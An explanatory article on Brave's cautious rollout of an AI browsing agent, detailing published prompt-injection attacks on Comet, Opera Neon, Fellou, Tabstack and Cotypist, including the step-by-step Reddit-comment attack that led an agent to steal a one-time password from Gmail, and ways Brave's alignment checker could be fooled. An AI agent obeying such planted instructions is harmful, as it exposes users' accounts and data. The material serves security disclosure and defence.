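# Brave's cautious development of an AI browsing agent under Brendan Eich

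## Why did Brave call AI browsing dangerous while building it?

Brave Software is a San Francisco company that makes the Brave web browser, which blocks advertisements and third-party trackers by default. Its co-founder and chief executive, Brendan Eich, created JavaScript, the programming language that runs inside most web pages. In December 2025 Brave opened a feature called AI browsing to users of Nightly, its test build. The feature uses an AI agent to open pages, click and fill in forms for the user. When it announced the feature, Brave warned that agentic browsing, which means letting an AI act on websites, is "inherently dangerous". By then, its security staff had spent months publishing flaws in other companies' AI browsers while its developers worked on Brave's own agent.

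Brave's selling point is privacy. It blocks other companies' ads and earns money from its own, which appear in its browser interface and search results. It also charges developers for access to its search index and offers paid versions of some free products. Brave (2025) counted 101 million monthly users at the end of September 2025. By July 2026 it reported 122.55 million a month and 51 million a day, according to PPC Land's *Brave Search gains a spot on Chrome's engine list* (2026). Its market share is still small. The network company Cloudflare put Brave at about 1% of global web traffic in late 2025, against 66% for Google's Chrome. An agent that leaked its users' mail would probably hurt Brave more than it would hurt a company with a weaker reputation for privacy.

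The agent works through Leo, the browser's built-in AI assistant. Leo arrived in November 2023 as a sidebar and needs no account, as TechRadar's *Brave Leo AI review* notes. It answers questions about web pages, PDFs and videos, and users can choose from language models including Claude, Llama and Qwen. Leo keeps the chat history on the user's device.

### What changes when an assistant can act

An assistant that summarises a page about flights to London produces text, which may mislead the reader if it is wrong, but the reader can still check it. An agent told to book a flight for next Friday has to visit the airline's site, choose a fare, enter the passenger's details and pay, so an agent's mistakes can include making purchases or sending messages the user didn't want.

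To do this kind of work, the agent needs to be logged in to each site as the user. When someone enters a password, the site stores a small file, called a cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, which keeps the session logged in without asking for the password again. Blockworks reported that Eich told a conference audience, "The cookie was for keeping your login tokens," and complained that advertisers had turned cookies to tracking. For agents, the original login purpose matters more than tracking, because whatever operates a browser with live sessions can act as the user on every one of those sites.

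To stop websites from exploiting this, browsers have long had a rule that content from one origin (roughly, one site) may not read or interact with content from another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes the rule as a key component of browser security. A script on a shopping page cannot read the webmail open in the next tab, even though the same browser holds the login for both. A site can relax the rule for other sites it trusts through cross-origin resource sharing.

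The rule restricts what pages can do to each other, but a user can still read an email in one tab and type its contents into another. An agent that controls the browser can do the same. It can open the webmail, read it, go back to the shopping page and enter what it found, without either page's code accessing the other page. So a hostile page that manages to steer the agent gains access that its own scripts could never have had.

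A browser's exposure to attack depends a good deal on how its makers built the agent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven agentic browsers and found that they differed widely in what they let the agent see and act on. The University of Washington reported that four created ways to bypass the same-origin policy, and that the researchers successfully attacked one of them.

### The Comet attack

Brave's own staff had published a working attack of this kind in August 2025, against Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Artem Chaikin, a senior mobile security engineer at Brave, did the research and wrote it up with Shivan Kaul Sahib, its vice-president for privacy and security. The two explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that they had been looking at rival products to compare them with Brave's unfinished agent.

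The technique is indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, image or document, and an AI that was only meant to read the material follows them. The demonstration against Comet ran like this:

1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.
2. The user opens the thread and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page.
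3. Comet sends part of the page, comment included, to its language model without separating it from the user's request. The model treats the hidden instructions as something the user wants done.
4. The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
5. It starts a fresh login with that address, through a variant of Perplexity's web address that the existing session does not cover. Perplexity emails the user a one-time password.
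6. The agent opens Gmail, where the user already has a session, and reads the password.
7. It posts the email address and the password as a reply to the original Reddit comment.

The attacker reads the reply and can then take over the user's Perplexity account. The user does nothing after clicking the summary button.

The attack worked without any website malfunctioning. Perplexity sent a one-time password to confirm that the person logging in could read the mailbox, which the agent could do. Gmail showed the message to the account owner's browser, as it normally would. The attacker needed only a comment in plain English on a site where anyone can post, with no website or malicious code. The user had asked for a summary of a Reddit thread, which required none of the access that the attack used.

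Chaikin and Kaul Sahib warned that the same method could reach bank accounts, corporate systems and cloud storage. They were extrapolating from the one account they took over. The extrapolation seems fair for reading private data but is less certain for moving money, since many banks require a separate confirmation before a payment. They described a demonstration, with no known victims, and gave no figure for how often the attack worked.

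Perplexity struggled to fix the flaw, which Chaikin and Kaul Sahib reported on 25 July 2025. It acknowledged the flaw two days later and put in a first fix, but a retest on 28 July showed that the fix was incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish a post about the flaw. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was fixed, and Brave published the post on 20 August. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again and added a note to the post.

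That sequence is some evidence about the problem itself as well as about Perplexity. A conventional security flaw is usually in a particular piece of code, and correcting that code removes it. Here the attacker writes in ordinary language and can rephrase the attack. Brave's post made four recommendations to browser makers, though the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought they were unlikely to work.

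### Screenshots, visible text and hidden HTML

In October 2025 the same two researchers published three more cases, which make it harder to blame the first broken product on one company's carelessness.

Two of them appeared on 21 October. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib wrote instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background, which a person would overlook. Comet's software extracted the words from the image and passed them to the model alongside the user's question. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib could not establish exactly how the extraction worked, because Comet's code is not public, but they showed that filtering a page's text is not enough when instructions can also come from an image. They had reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October.

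Fellou, another AI browser, resisted hidden instructions to some degree but treated visible text as trusted input. The attack also required less of the user, who only had to ask Fellou to go to a website, not summarize it. Fellou then sent the site's content to the model, and text on the page could override the user's request. Brave reported this to Fellou on 20 August and published its findings two months later. The post's timeline lists no reply or fix from Fellou.

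Opera Neon is the most useful of the three cases because the vendor published its own account. In *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib report placing instructions in a fully transparent part of a page's HTML, the code that describes its content. Visitors couldn't see the instructions, but the assistant received them with the rest of the code. When the user asked for a summary, the agent went to the user's Opera account page, copied the email address and sent it to the researchers' server.

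Opera confirmed that the attack worked but classed the risk as low. Its engineers could reproduce the attack in only 10% of attempts, since a language model does not respond identically each time. They rated its complexity as high because an attacker had to lure the user to a particular page and the user then had to give a suitable command. Opera also pointed to protections already in the browser. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib called the general situation "terrifying" because an agent in control of the browser "is effectively treated as you".

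Both descriptions can be accurate. An attack that works one time in ten is unlikely to succeed against a chosen individual, but it is much more useful to an attacker whose page thousands of people visit, since asking for a summary is one of the most common uses of such a browser. Opera's figure also applies to only one set of instructions, and nobody has reported what success rate a patient attacker could reach by refining them.

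Brave submitted its report on 14 October through Opera's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Opera closed it on 17 October as not applicable. According to Opera, the system had wrongly classified the report as a placeholder because it lacked written steps for reproducing the attack. Opera's staff found it during a manual check on 20 October, asked Brave to delay publication, and had a fix in place that night, about eleven hours later. Brave's researchers confirmed early the next morning that their attack no longer worked. Neon was then in early access, so few people can have been exposed.

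### The cause Brave named

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib traced all these attacks to the same failure. The browsers did not clearly separate what the user had typed from what a web page contained when they assembled the model's input, yet they let the model's output trigger powerful actions.

The boundary is hard to keep because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page's contents all enter one stream, the context window, and the model produces its next words from the whole of it. A browser can label the page's text, but the labels are also text, and the model may ignore them. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats it as well known that language models cannot tell data from instructions. Brave has a commercial interest in showing that its rivals are unsafe, but its warnings are more credible because Trail of Bits, a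 security firm outside the browser business, starts from the same premise, and because Perplexity and Opera each accepted Brave's reports and changed their products.

The other part, the power to act, determines how much damage follows. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, which Brave published in June 2026, describes tests of two products that were both misled by planted instructions. Tabstack, a Mozilla service that lets AI agents use the web, was asked to summarise a page. It followed hidden text to another site, entered the conversation so far into a form there, and submitted it. Cotypist, an autocomplete program that runs entirely on a Mac, picked up instructions from a local document, but it could only suggest the wrong words or show a stored credential as a suggestion, and the user had to press a key to accept. Mozilla confirmed the Tabstack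 flaw within a day and had fixed it by 1 June, but Brave concluded that nobody can fully solve the problem within the current architecture of language models.

This is what "inherently" refers to in Brave's warning. The phrase first appeared in the October 2025 post on screenshots, which said agentic browsing would stay dangerous until there were "categorical safety improvements" across browsers. When Brave used it again in December to introduce its own feature, the company added that even without an attacker, the model may misread what the user wants and do something harmful. The same request can also produce different actions each time, which makes it difficult to list in advance everything an agent might do. Brave's engineers wrote that they wanted to avoid "whack-a-mole", the endless patching of one vulnerability after another. Perplexity's experience that summer was a fair example of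 this.

### Brave's own agent

Brave had made its plan for an agent public before its researchers found the Comet flaw. Matt McAlister, who runs Brave's premium products, set out a roadmap for Leo in *Building Browser AI*. Brave lists it under 30 June 2025, less than four weeks before Chaikin and Kaul Sahib first wrote to Perplexity. McAlister described "agentic AI" as work in progress. The functions in development included navigation, filling in forms, controlling tabs, and running tasks across several sites or in the background. Later plans included scheduled jobs, such as watching for concert tickets within a price range, and shopping tools that would manage a cart or make a booking.

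McAlister also drew a contrast that Brave has relied on since. He wrote that some browsers give their AI access to the user's logged-in sessions, whereas Brave was still refining its safeguards and would not release the agent until they were ready. Brave repeats the plan in its security posts. It opens the August account of the Comet attack by announcing that Leo will browse on the user's behalf, and in the Opera post it promises news of its own agent within weeks.

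Eich has said little in public about agents. His clearest statement on AI from this period accompanied the announcement that Brave had passed 100 million users, which PPC Land's *Brave browser reaches 100 million monthly users* (2025) dates to 1 October 2025. As Brave expanded its AI products, he said, "we will continue to design for privacy-by-default", and he expected this to drive the company's next wave of growth. He was speaking about AI products in general and did not mention prompt injection, logins or what an agent should be allowed to do. The same announcement promised to keep Leo's coming agent away from the user's other tabs, but that passage is unsigned company text. A year later Eich was still chief executive and answering users directly on other subjects. *Brave CEO acknowledges Apple integration issues, pledges fixes for passwords and spellcheck* (Cubbins, 2026) reports his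 promise to improve how the browser works on Apple devices.

The warnings are therefore best credited to Chaikin and Kaul Sahib. Assessing his own work in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Kaul Sahib writes that it influenced how other vendors released their agents, and that OpenAI adopted several of the recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

In its December announcement, Brave justified going ahead by saying that an agent could research a topic across many sites, compare prices between shops or test discount codes before a purchase, and that the feature might become standard in browsers. It also argued that it could not make the agent safe for everyone without first learning from early testers. Competition appears to have played a part too. Luke Mulks, Brave's vice-president of business operations, named Comet and Atlas in an interview for *How Brave Is Taking on Google By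 Leveraging Privacy in Web3* (Guzman, 2026). "We want to do agentic things in Brave too," he said, provided they stayed within the company's "secure, user-first ethos".

A company can consistently call a product dangerous and build it if it can keep the damage small, and that is in effect Brave's position. This does not fit easily with the company's earlier standard. In August, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib had written that browser makers must have "robust defenses" in place before they deploy agents with powerful access to the web. In December, Brave described its protections as the minimum it considered necessary even for early testing, and told testers that these protections would not eliminate the risk of prompt injection.

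## How does Brave's design limit what the agent can do?

Brave announced AI browsing on 10 December 2025, when it was available only in Nightly. That day, a Privacy Guides forum member with the username yes (2025) quoted the announcement's opening words in *AI browsing in Brave now available for early testing*. Brave has since edited the announcement to reflect a wider release, but its list of safeguards is largely the same as the one Thurrott's *Brave Makes New AI Browsing Mode Available for Early Testing* gave at launch.

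Some of these safeguards are fixed rules in the browser's code, which apply whatever the AI model does and which an attacker's text can't change. Others work only if the user notices an attack or a model recognises it, and an attacker's text can sway a model.

### Starting a session

To try the feature in December, testers had to install Nightly on a desktop computer, turn on a feature flag (a switch on a secondary settings page for experimental features) and restart the browser. Clicking a new icon in Leo then opened a separate window for the agent. Brave did not require a paid subscription. It told testers on its support page to avoid sensitive tasks.

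Leo may suggest AI browsing for a request, but no session starts without the user's consent. In October, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib had asked all browser makers to adopt this rule until agentic browsing became safer. A request for a summary, which set off the Comet attack, does not start Brave's agent.

Brave gives the agent's window its own look, as it does for private windows, so users can tell which mode they are in. The agent works in an open tab, and the chat lists each step it takes. The user can pause or stop it at any point. Typical tasks on the support page include finding the cheapest seller of a product, putting several items in a shop's cart and looking for discount codes. Long tasks may reach a limit on the number of requests, and the agent then stops until the user tells it to continue.

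### The isolated profile

When the user first turns on AI browsing, Brave creates a new browser profile for it. The profile has its own cookies, caches and other site data, and it starts with none of the user's logins. If the agent opens Gmail, it gets the sign-in page, even if the user's inbox is open in another window.

Keeping the agent's storage separate is probably the most important protection in the design, because it still works after the AI has failed. A hostile page could take complete control of the agent and still have no bank session or mailbox to use. Brave justifies the separation as a way to limit harm when other defences fail, and calls it the safest approach "for now". In his June roadmap, McAlister had promised separate storage for the agent and restrictions on its access to extensions.

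However, the profile is no longer empty once the user logs in to a site. Brave says on its support page that the profile and its data remain after the window closes, and that the profile then appears in the browser's list for later use. A tester who signs in to webmail on Monday so that the agent can find a receipt may therefore still be giving it access to the mailbox on Thursday, during an unrelated task. The user can clear the profile's data or delete the profile, but only by hand in the browser's settings.

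Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025) advised readers never to enter login credentials in Leo, especially in AI browsing. Following that advice keeps the isolation intact but rules out many tasks someone might want an agent to do, such as sorting mail or managing a booking. Most of Brave's own examples are research and shopping tasks that need no account, at least until the user pays.

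### Pages the agent cannot open

Brave also blocks the agent from four kinds of page. Its support page gives only "security reasons" for such limits, but the risks are fairly easy to infer:

- **Internal browser pages**, such as settings. An agent that could open these might switch off the browser's own protections.
- **Pages without HTTPS**, the encrypted form of web connection. Someone on the same network could alter an unencrypted page on its way to the user and add instructions for the agent.
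- **Extension pages in the Chrome Web Store.** Extensions can read and change what a user sees on many sites, so a manipulated agent could do lasting damage by installing one.
- **Sites that Safe Browsing flags.** Safe Browsing is Google's list of dangerous sites, including known phishing pages.

These blocks are dependable because they don't rely on a model's judgement, but they cover only a small part of the problem. The Comet attack involved only ordinary sites. Its instructions were in a comment on Reddit, an encrypted and reputable site that no such list would exclude.

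### Logs, memory and data retention

The agent keeps a log of each session inside its profile. It cannot delete the log by itself, so a manipulated agent should not be able to erase the record. The user can read or delete the log. The log does not prevent damage, but it helps a user who notices an odd result work out which passwords to change.

Memory creates a different risk. Leo can save facts about the user, such as preferences, and Brave lets AI browsing use them in later tasks. If an attacker got an instruction saved as a memory, it would return with each new session, even if the user never revisited the hostile page. Brave therefore shows the user every memory that Leo proposes to save and lets the user undo it. This protection depends on the user reading the notice and recognising that something is wrong with the memory.

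Undo applies to memories but not to actions on websites. McAlister's roadmap had listed rollback among the guardrails for agents, but the December announcement does not include it. Rollback would be hard to provide because a browser cannot recall an email or cancel an order that a shop has accepted.

Brave also promises not to log or retain conversations on its servers or train models on them. Its support page adds that an intermediary server hides the user's IP address. These promises cover only Brave's own handling of the data, so they don't prevent a hostile page from tricking the agent into typing the same data into a form. At launch, AI browsing did not support models running on the user's own computer, so testers had to send their requests to a remote model. Privacy Guides urged them to be careful about what they gave it.

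### The alignment checker

Within its profile, and outside the blocked pages, the agent's behaviour depends on AI models. Brave uses models whose developers have trained them to resist prompt injection, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and gives them standing security instructions. It then has a second model, the alignment checker, review the work of the first, which it calls the task model. A single step runs roughly like this:

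1. The task model receives the system prompt (the standing instructions that Brave wrote), the user's request and the content of the page.
2. It proposes an action, such as clicking a button or opening another site.
3. The checker receives the system prompt, the user's request and the task model's response. It does not receive the page itself.
4. If the proposed action matches the request, the agent goes ahead. If it does not, Brave warns the user and waits for explicit permission.

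If a user asks for the cheapest pair of a certain model of headphones, a proposal to type the model's name into a shop's search box fits the request, but a proposal to open the user's webmail does not. The checker can detect this mismatch without any information about the page that prompted the proposal.

Because the checker does not see the page, text planted there can influence the checker only indirectly, through the output of the task model, which has read the page. Brave admits that a hostile page can subvert this output "to specifically attack the alignment checker model". An attacker might, for example, get the task model to describe the visit to the webmail as a necessary step in finding a discount code. The checker would then have to evaluate a plausible explanation without seeing where it came from. The announcement gives no figure for how many attacks the checker catches or how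 often it flags harmless actions.

Google had described a similar component for Chrome two days earlier, and CyberInsider noted the resemblance. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) says that Google's "User Alignment Critic" receives only metadata about the proposed action. That seems to be less information than Brave's checker gets, since Brave's receives the task model's response, though how much less depends on what Google counts as metadata. Parker acknowledges that the critic therefore has less context, but argues that its job is also simpler.

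The two companies also handle a rejected action differently. Chrome's critic blocks the action and tells the planning model to try again, and the agent can return control to the user if it keeps failing. Brave asks the user immediately. The user may know that an odd-looking step is legitimate when a model might not. But a user who wants the task finished may approve a step they would have refused with more thought.

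### Why Brave rejected permission prompts for each site

Brave chose not to ask the user for permission every time the agent reached a new site. The company explained that, in its developers' experience, frequent prompts with little useful information "train users to ignore warnings". A price comparison across ten shops would produce ten prompts, nearly all about harmless sites, and by the fifth most people would probably be clicking without reading. Brave decided to prompt users only for specific actions that its models detect as risky. It left open the possibility of revisiting this choice after hearing from users and researchers.

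The argument is reasonable for shopping and research, but weaker for the Comet attack. A user who asked for a summary of a Reddit thread and then saw a request to let the agent act on Gmail would have had good reason to stop.

The larger drawback is that the user's permission no longer works as a separate defence, because the prompt appears only when the checker objects. An attacker who fools the checker also prevents the prompt. Some of Chrome's confirmations do not depend on a model in this way. Parker describes a fixed list of sensitive sites, including banking and medical ones, which the agent may not visit until the user agrees. Chrome also asks before the agent signs in to a site with a saved password. Before purchases and messages, the agent "will try to pause", which is a weaker commitment.

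Brave may not have fully avoided the fatigue problem either. In a troubleshooting entry on its support page, Brave tells testers whose agent keeps asking for permission that this is expected for sensitive actions and that they should review each one before agreeing. The approval step can also contain ordinary software bugs. Releasebot's *Brave Release Notes* list a November 2026 Android fix for a flaw that let a compromised part of Leo's chat approve requests without direct action by the user.

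### The August recommendations and the December design

The four recommendations that Chaikin and Kaul Sahib made in August 2025 seem a fair standard for judging Brave's agent, because Brave's own staff wrote them while the company was building it.

| Recommendation, August 2025 | Brave's design, December 2025 | How far they match |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the user's instructions from page content when sending both to the model | Security rules in the system prompt; a checker that does not see the page | Partly |
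| Check the model's proposed actions against the user's request | The alignment checker | Closely |
| Require the user's confirmation for sensitive actions | Permission for actions that the checker flags | Partly |
| Isolate agentic browsing from regular browsing | A separate profile that the user must open | Closely |

The announcement does not describe how Brave applies the first recommendation, separating the user's words from the page, within the task model's own input. No such separation could be complete, and Chaikin and Kaul Sahib had written that once a model has received both, the browser must treat its output as potentially unsafe. By June 2026 Brave was expanding its defences with structural separation, "least privilege" (giving each component only the access it needs) and information flow control, which restricts where data from a given source may go. This suggests the company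 did not consider the December protections sufficient in the long run.

Brave departed most clearly from its own advice on the third recommendation. In August, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib wrote that sensitive actions should require the user's involvement whatever the agent had planned. For example, sending an email should "always prompt the user to confirm" immediately beforehand. In December, the agent could send an email without a prompt if the checker considered it consistent with the request. On its support page, Brave promises consent prompts for "sensitive actions that might have been injected by an attacker", so a prompt still depends on detecting a possible attack.

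Brave's case against frequent prompts does not really justify this change, because it concerned vague questions about whole sites, which users see often and cannot easily assess. A confirmation before sending an email would appear much less often in most tasks, and the user could check the recipient and text. Brave could have rejected prompts for each site and still required confirmation for a short list of actions, such as sending messages and paying. Isolation makes the omission less serious, since an agent without access to a mailbox has little opportunity to send email, but it does not help a user who has logged in.

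The fourth recommendation went further than a separate profile. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib wanted permissions to be as small as possible and said Brave was working towards "fine-grained permissions". The December design isolates the agent from the user's main profile but does not divide up the agent's own profile, so every task gives the agent access to all the accounts the user has opened there. Google's plan for Chrome sets narrower limits. A separate component decides which sites are relevant to the current task, and the browser restricts the agent to those. Chrome needs such limits more because its agent works in the browser where the user is already logged in. The first version in Chrome was also simpler than the full plan, which would distinguish sites the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type.

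### Running the Comet attack against Brave's design

The Comet attack shows how these parts would work together. What follows is reasoning from Brave's documents and not the result of a test.

If a user opens the Reddit thread in the regular browser and asks Leo for a summary, the hidden comment may distort the summary. But Leo cannot start AI browsing without the user's consent, so the attack should go no further.

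Now suppose the user starts AI browsing and asks the agent to summarise the thread. The profile is new, and the user has not logged in to anything. Suppose also that the planted comment fools both models. The agent opens the Perplexity account page but finds no session there, so it cannot read the user's email address. It goes to Gmail and reaches a sign-in page, so it cannot collect the one-time password. It could not post a reply on Reddit either. The takeover fails even though the agent tried to follow the attacker's instructions. The agent could still leak whatever the user had typed into the conversation by entering it in a form on the attacker's site, as happened with Tabstack.

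The outcome is much less certain if the user is still logged in to Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit in the agent's profile, perhaps from another task weeks earlier. All three sites use HTTPS and none is likely to be on the Safe Browsing list, so the page restrictions do not apply. Brave does not ask for permission when the agent moves between sites. The email login matters most because, even without the other two accounts, an attacker could rewrite the comment to make the agent take the address from Gmail and send the password to a site the attacker controlled.

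The remaining safeguards are the task model's training, the alignment checker and the user. This attack would be fairly easy for the checker to detect. The user asked only for a summary of one thread, but the agent would have to propose opening an account page, starting a login, reading email and posting a reply. Any of these proposals should produce a warning. Detection would be harder if the user had asked the agent to go through the week's messages and answer the urgent ones, because the task would then include reading mail and sending replies, and a hostile instruction could look like part of it.

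The user could also see the agent open Gmail in its tab and stop it, but only if they were watching. Brave's roadmap had presented being free to work on something else while the agent runs as one of its attractions. The session log would show afterwards what had happened, but by then the attacker might already have used the password.

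## How far has Brave released the agent since the first test?

By December 2026, people using the ordinary desktop version of Brave could turn on AI browsing, but Brave still treated it as an early test. In a note dated 5 May 2026 on its original announcement, Brave said the feature had moved from Nightly to early testing in all release channels. AI browsing stayed behind a feature flag and off by default.

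Brave put AI browsing in Release, the version most people use, while still calling it a test. Normally, a new feature starts in the Nightly channel, which changes every night and may contain bugs that destroy data. It then moves to Beta and reaches Release after final testing.

The move made the agent much easier to try, since testers no longer had to install a second browser. It also made the isolated profile more important. People who installed Nightly just to try the agent probably had few accounts open there, but those who turn on the flag in their everyday browser may have their bank and email logins in another profile of the same browser. Brave's May note lists no new safeguards for the wider release, and Brave has not said how many people have turned the feature on.

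Some users may have had access to the agent before May. A Mac user's report on Brave's community forum, *Brave crash in Leo AI chat after submitting task commands* (2026), describes a crash on 3 March while using Leo's "browsing/agent workflow". The user was running version 1.87.191, which fits the Release series that had reached 1.87.190, according to a forum copy of Brave's notes, *New Update Brave Browser release info*. If the user meant AI browsing, the flag already worked in the ordinary browser two months before Brave said so.

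### The flag and the missing mobile version

TechRadar reported in July 2026 that AI browsing had been in early testing across all Brave channels since May. In June, Brave's support page still listed the feature as available only in Nightly, so the page was most likely out of date. The page limited AI browsing to Windows, macOS and Linux, with Android and iOS versions planned for later.

Brave appears to have kept the agent behind a flag. *Brave Leo Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security company Adversa AI that was available in August, described agentic browsing as opt-in and behind a flag. Releasebot's entries for Brave releases from 21 October to 2 December 2026 don't mention removing the flag, turning the feature on by default or bringing it to phones.

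That omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because Brave also left AI browsing out of its notes for versions 1.88.127, 1.90.121 and 1.91.168, around the time the feature reached Release. A change to the flag could have gone unrecorded in the same way. But a general launch would be a major announcement for Brave, and there is no sign of one.

The agent has also had ordinary faults. In *Ai Browsing in Brave Leo*, a Nightly tester reported that Leo opened a new tab and left it blank when asked to open a site such as Gmail. The tester saw this on several computers, with extensions turned off.

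### Leo's tools outside AI browsing

While AI browsing stayed behind its flag, Brave gave ordinary Leo some ability to act. In June 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) described a tool in Nightly that lets Leo manage the user's open tabs. Leo first asks for permission, which covers only the current conversation. Brave enabled the tool in the Release version that summer (*Release Channel 1.93.129* notes).

The tab tool went from Nightly to general use within months, while AI browsing was still in testing after a year. The difference makes sense because a manipulated assistant can do far less harm by managing tabs than by filling in forms. However, ordinary Leo works in the user's regular profile, without the isolation that protects AI browsing. Users who don't want Leo can choose Brave Origin, a version of the browser without it, which reached the stable channel in 2026.

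### The November approval flaw

On 5 November 2026, Brave released version 1.99.55, which fixed a flaw in how Leo handled the user's approval. According to Brave's notes, a "compromised Leo conversation frame could approve AI Chat tool-use requests" without direct action by the user. The fix, numbered 59703, went to desktop and Android.

A tool-use request is the model's request to run one of the browser's functions. The conversation frame is the part of Leo's interface that shows the chat. A compromised frame is one that an attacker controls, probably by running code inside it. Planted text on a web page would not normally be enough to gain that control, so the attacker would first need another flaw, perhaps in the way Leo displays a model's answer. With control of the frame, the attacker could in effect press the approve button.

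This flaw is serious because the design relies on the user to decide when the alignment checker objects. Even if the checker correctly identified a harmful action and Brave displayed the warning, the attacker's code could approve the action in the user's place. Better detection would not prevent this. The browser has to verify that the approval came from a person, using a check that the attacker's code cannot reach.

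Brave does not say whether the flaw affected AI browsing. It fixed the flaw on Android, where it has not announced AI browsing, so the flaw evidently extended beyond the agent. The desktop agent probably had it too, since AI browsing runs through Leo's chat and its flag, "brave-ai-chat-agent-profile", suggests that the two share code. If the agent was affected, its isolated profile would still have limited an attacker to the accounts open in that profile.

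The entry has no "[Security]" label, which Brave puts on some other fixes, and no credit to an outside researcher, so Brave's own staff may have found the problem. The notes include no severity rating and no indication that anyone exploited it.

### Results of the doubled bug bounty

In December 2025 Brave offered twice its usual reward for valid security flaws in AI browsing. A year later, no results of that offer appear to be public. Releasebot lists several fixes in autumn 2026 for problems that people reported through HackerOne, the platform that runs Brave's bounty programme. The problems included two flaws in Reader Mode and a leak of ".onion" addresses, which belong to sites on the Tor anonymity network. Another involved navigation to "brave://" addresses, which are used for the browser's internal pages. AI browsing is supposed to keep the agent out of those pages, but Brave did not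 connect this problem with the agent.

Outsiders had looked at Leo before it could browse. In April 2025, stellersjay's *Brave Software* (2025), a HackerOne report, described a prompt injection through a patch, a file of code changes, on GitHub. That was eight months before the reward doubled. The lack of published findings since then could mean that researchers found little, that few looked, or that Brave has kept the reports private.

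### Tabstack, Cotypist and local models

Brave's researchers meanwhile kept testing other companies' products. Their June 2026 work on Mozilla's Tabstack and the Mac writing assistant Cotypist addressed the common belief that an AI model is safer for privacy if it runs on the user's own computer.

In the Tabstack test, hidden text on a page made the agent submit the user's conversation through an outside form. The text Brave published also told the agent to present the message it found there as the summary, and not to ask the user before proceeding. Tabstack's optional setting for restricting the agent in plain language was off by default.

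The most useful part of the result is the agent's recorded reasoning, which described the attacker's form as a resource it needed for the summary and each later step as progress on the task. A misled task model could give Brave's own alignment checker a similar explanation.

In the Cotypist test, an instruction in a local document made the program suggest "BANANA" as the next word while a researcher typed about the weather in London. Cotypist's team confirmed the problem on 2 June, a day after Brave reported it. Brave's timeline lists no fix.

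Brave concluded that running a model locally does not remove the risk, because a local model also receives trusted instructions and untrusted text together. Local models are usually less powerful, so they may be worse at telling the two apart. Two products are too few to show how large that difference is, and Brave did not run the same attack on a local and a remote model. The main argument doesn't depend on that comparison. Keeping data off a company's server protects it from that company, but a local agent with web access can still send the data to an attacker.

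Leo lets people connect a model of their choice, including one on their own machine, and Brave added tool support for such models in version 1.90.121. Brave promised on its support page to extend this choice to AI browsing in a future release. Users who chose their own model would gain privacy from the model provider, but they might weaken one of the agent's defences by replacing a model trained to resist prompt injection with one that had no such training.

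### Mozilla's repair

Mozilla published its own account of the Tabstack flaw, *Hardening AI Web Agents*. Its engineers assumed that injected text would sometimes fool the model, and tried to prevent this from leading to a data leak. They put a filter, written in ordinary code, between the agent's decisions and the browser:

- The agent may fill in controls such as search boxes, date pickers and sliders.
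- It may not fill in free-text or sensitive fields automatically, or submit a form containing data it entered without approval.
- Even a permitted form can send data only to the same host, roughly the same site, as the current page.
- A developer can exempt named sites for a single request or turn the protection off entirely.

When the filter blocks something, the instructions for overriding it go to the user but not to the model, so a hostile page cannot use the agent to persuade the user to turn the filter off.

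Mozilla also wraps text from the web in labels that mark it as external. It calls this a structural boundary because ordinary code adds the labels. But the labels work only if the model follows them, so they are a weaker protection than the form filter.

Mozilla's filter addresses a gap in Brave's isolated profile, which does not stop the conversation itself from leaking. Brave relies on its models to prevent that, while Mozilla blocks the free-text field in code. The filter also stops the agent from completing many legitimate forms without approval or an exemption, which would be a real inconvenience in a browser meant to do such work.

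There may also be a gap in Mozilla's rule about hosts. If the agent is already on the attacker's site, a form disguised as a search box could send data to that same site and satisfy the rule. Mozilla says unknown page hosts "fail closed", meaning the filter blocks them, but it does not explain which hosts count as unknown. Brave confirmed that the repair stopped its original attack, but not that it would stop every variation.

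### WebMCP

In August 2026, Brave was testing WebMCP, another way for Leo to act on websites. *Brave browser is testing WebMCP* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that the test was in Nightly and would let Leo interact with sites directly, without navigating their pages manually. Brave did not mention WebMCP in its release notes from late October to early December, so there is no evidence that it had reached the Release version.

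WebMCP is a proposed web standard. Engineers at Microsoft and Google set out the idea in August 2025, in Walderman, Nolan and colleagues' *WebMCP API Proposal*. At present an agent has to work out which box on a page is for the date and which button makes the booking. With WebMCP, the site offers the agent a list of functions, which the proposal calls tools. A booking might work like this:

1. The restaurant's page registers a tool called "bookSlot" with the browser and lists the information it needs, such as date, time, name and email address.
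2. The browser presents the tool to the agent, along with the page's address and title.
3. The agent fills in the values and calls the tool.
4. The page's own code makes the booking and returns the result.

Chrome for Developers (2026) presents this as more reliable than having an agent click through a page. It also explains that, by default, a page from one site cannot offer tools from inside a frame on another site's page. For example, an advertisement embedded in a shop's page could not add its own tools unless the shop allowed it.

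The main security benefit for Brave would probably be that the agent's proposed actions are clearer. An alignment checker can assess a request to call "bookSlot" for 2 p.m. on Friday more easily than a request to click a button, and the user could check the same details before approving. Sites can also mark whether a tool only reads information or changes something, and Chrome for Developers expects users to stay involved in granting permission and confirming actions. Brave could use these labels to require confirmation for every tool that sends a message or makes a purchase, even if the checker doesn't object.

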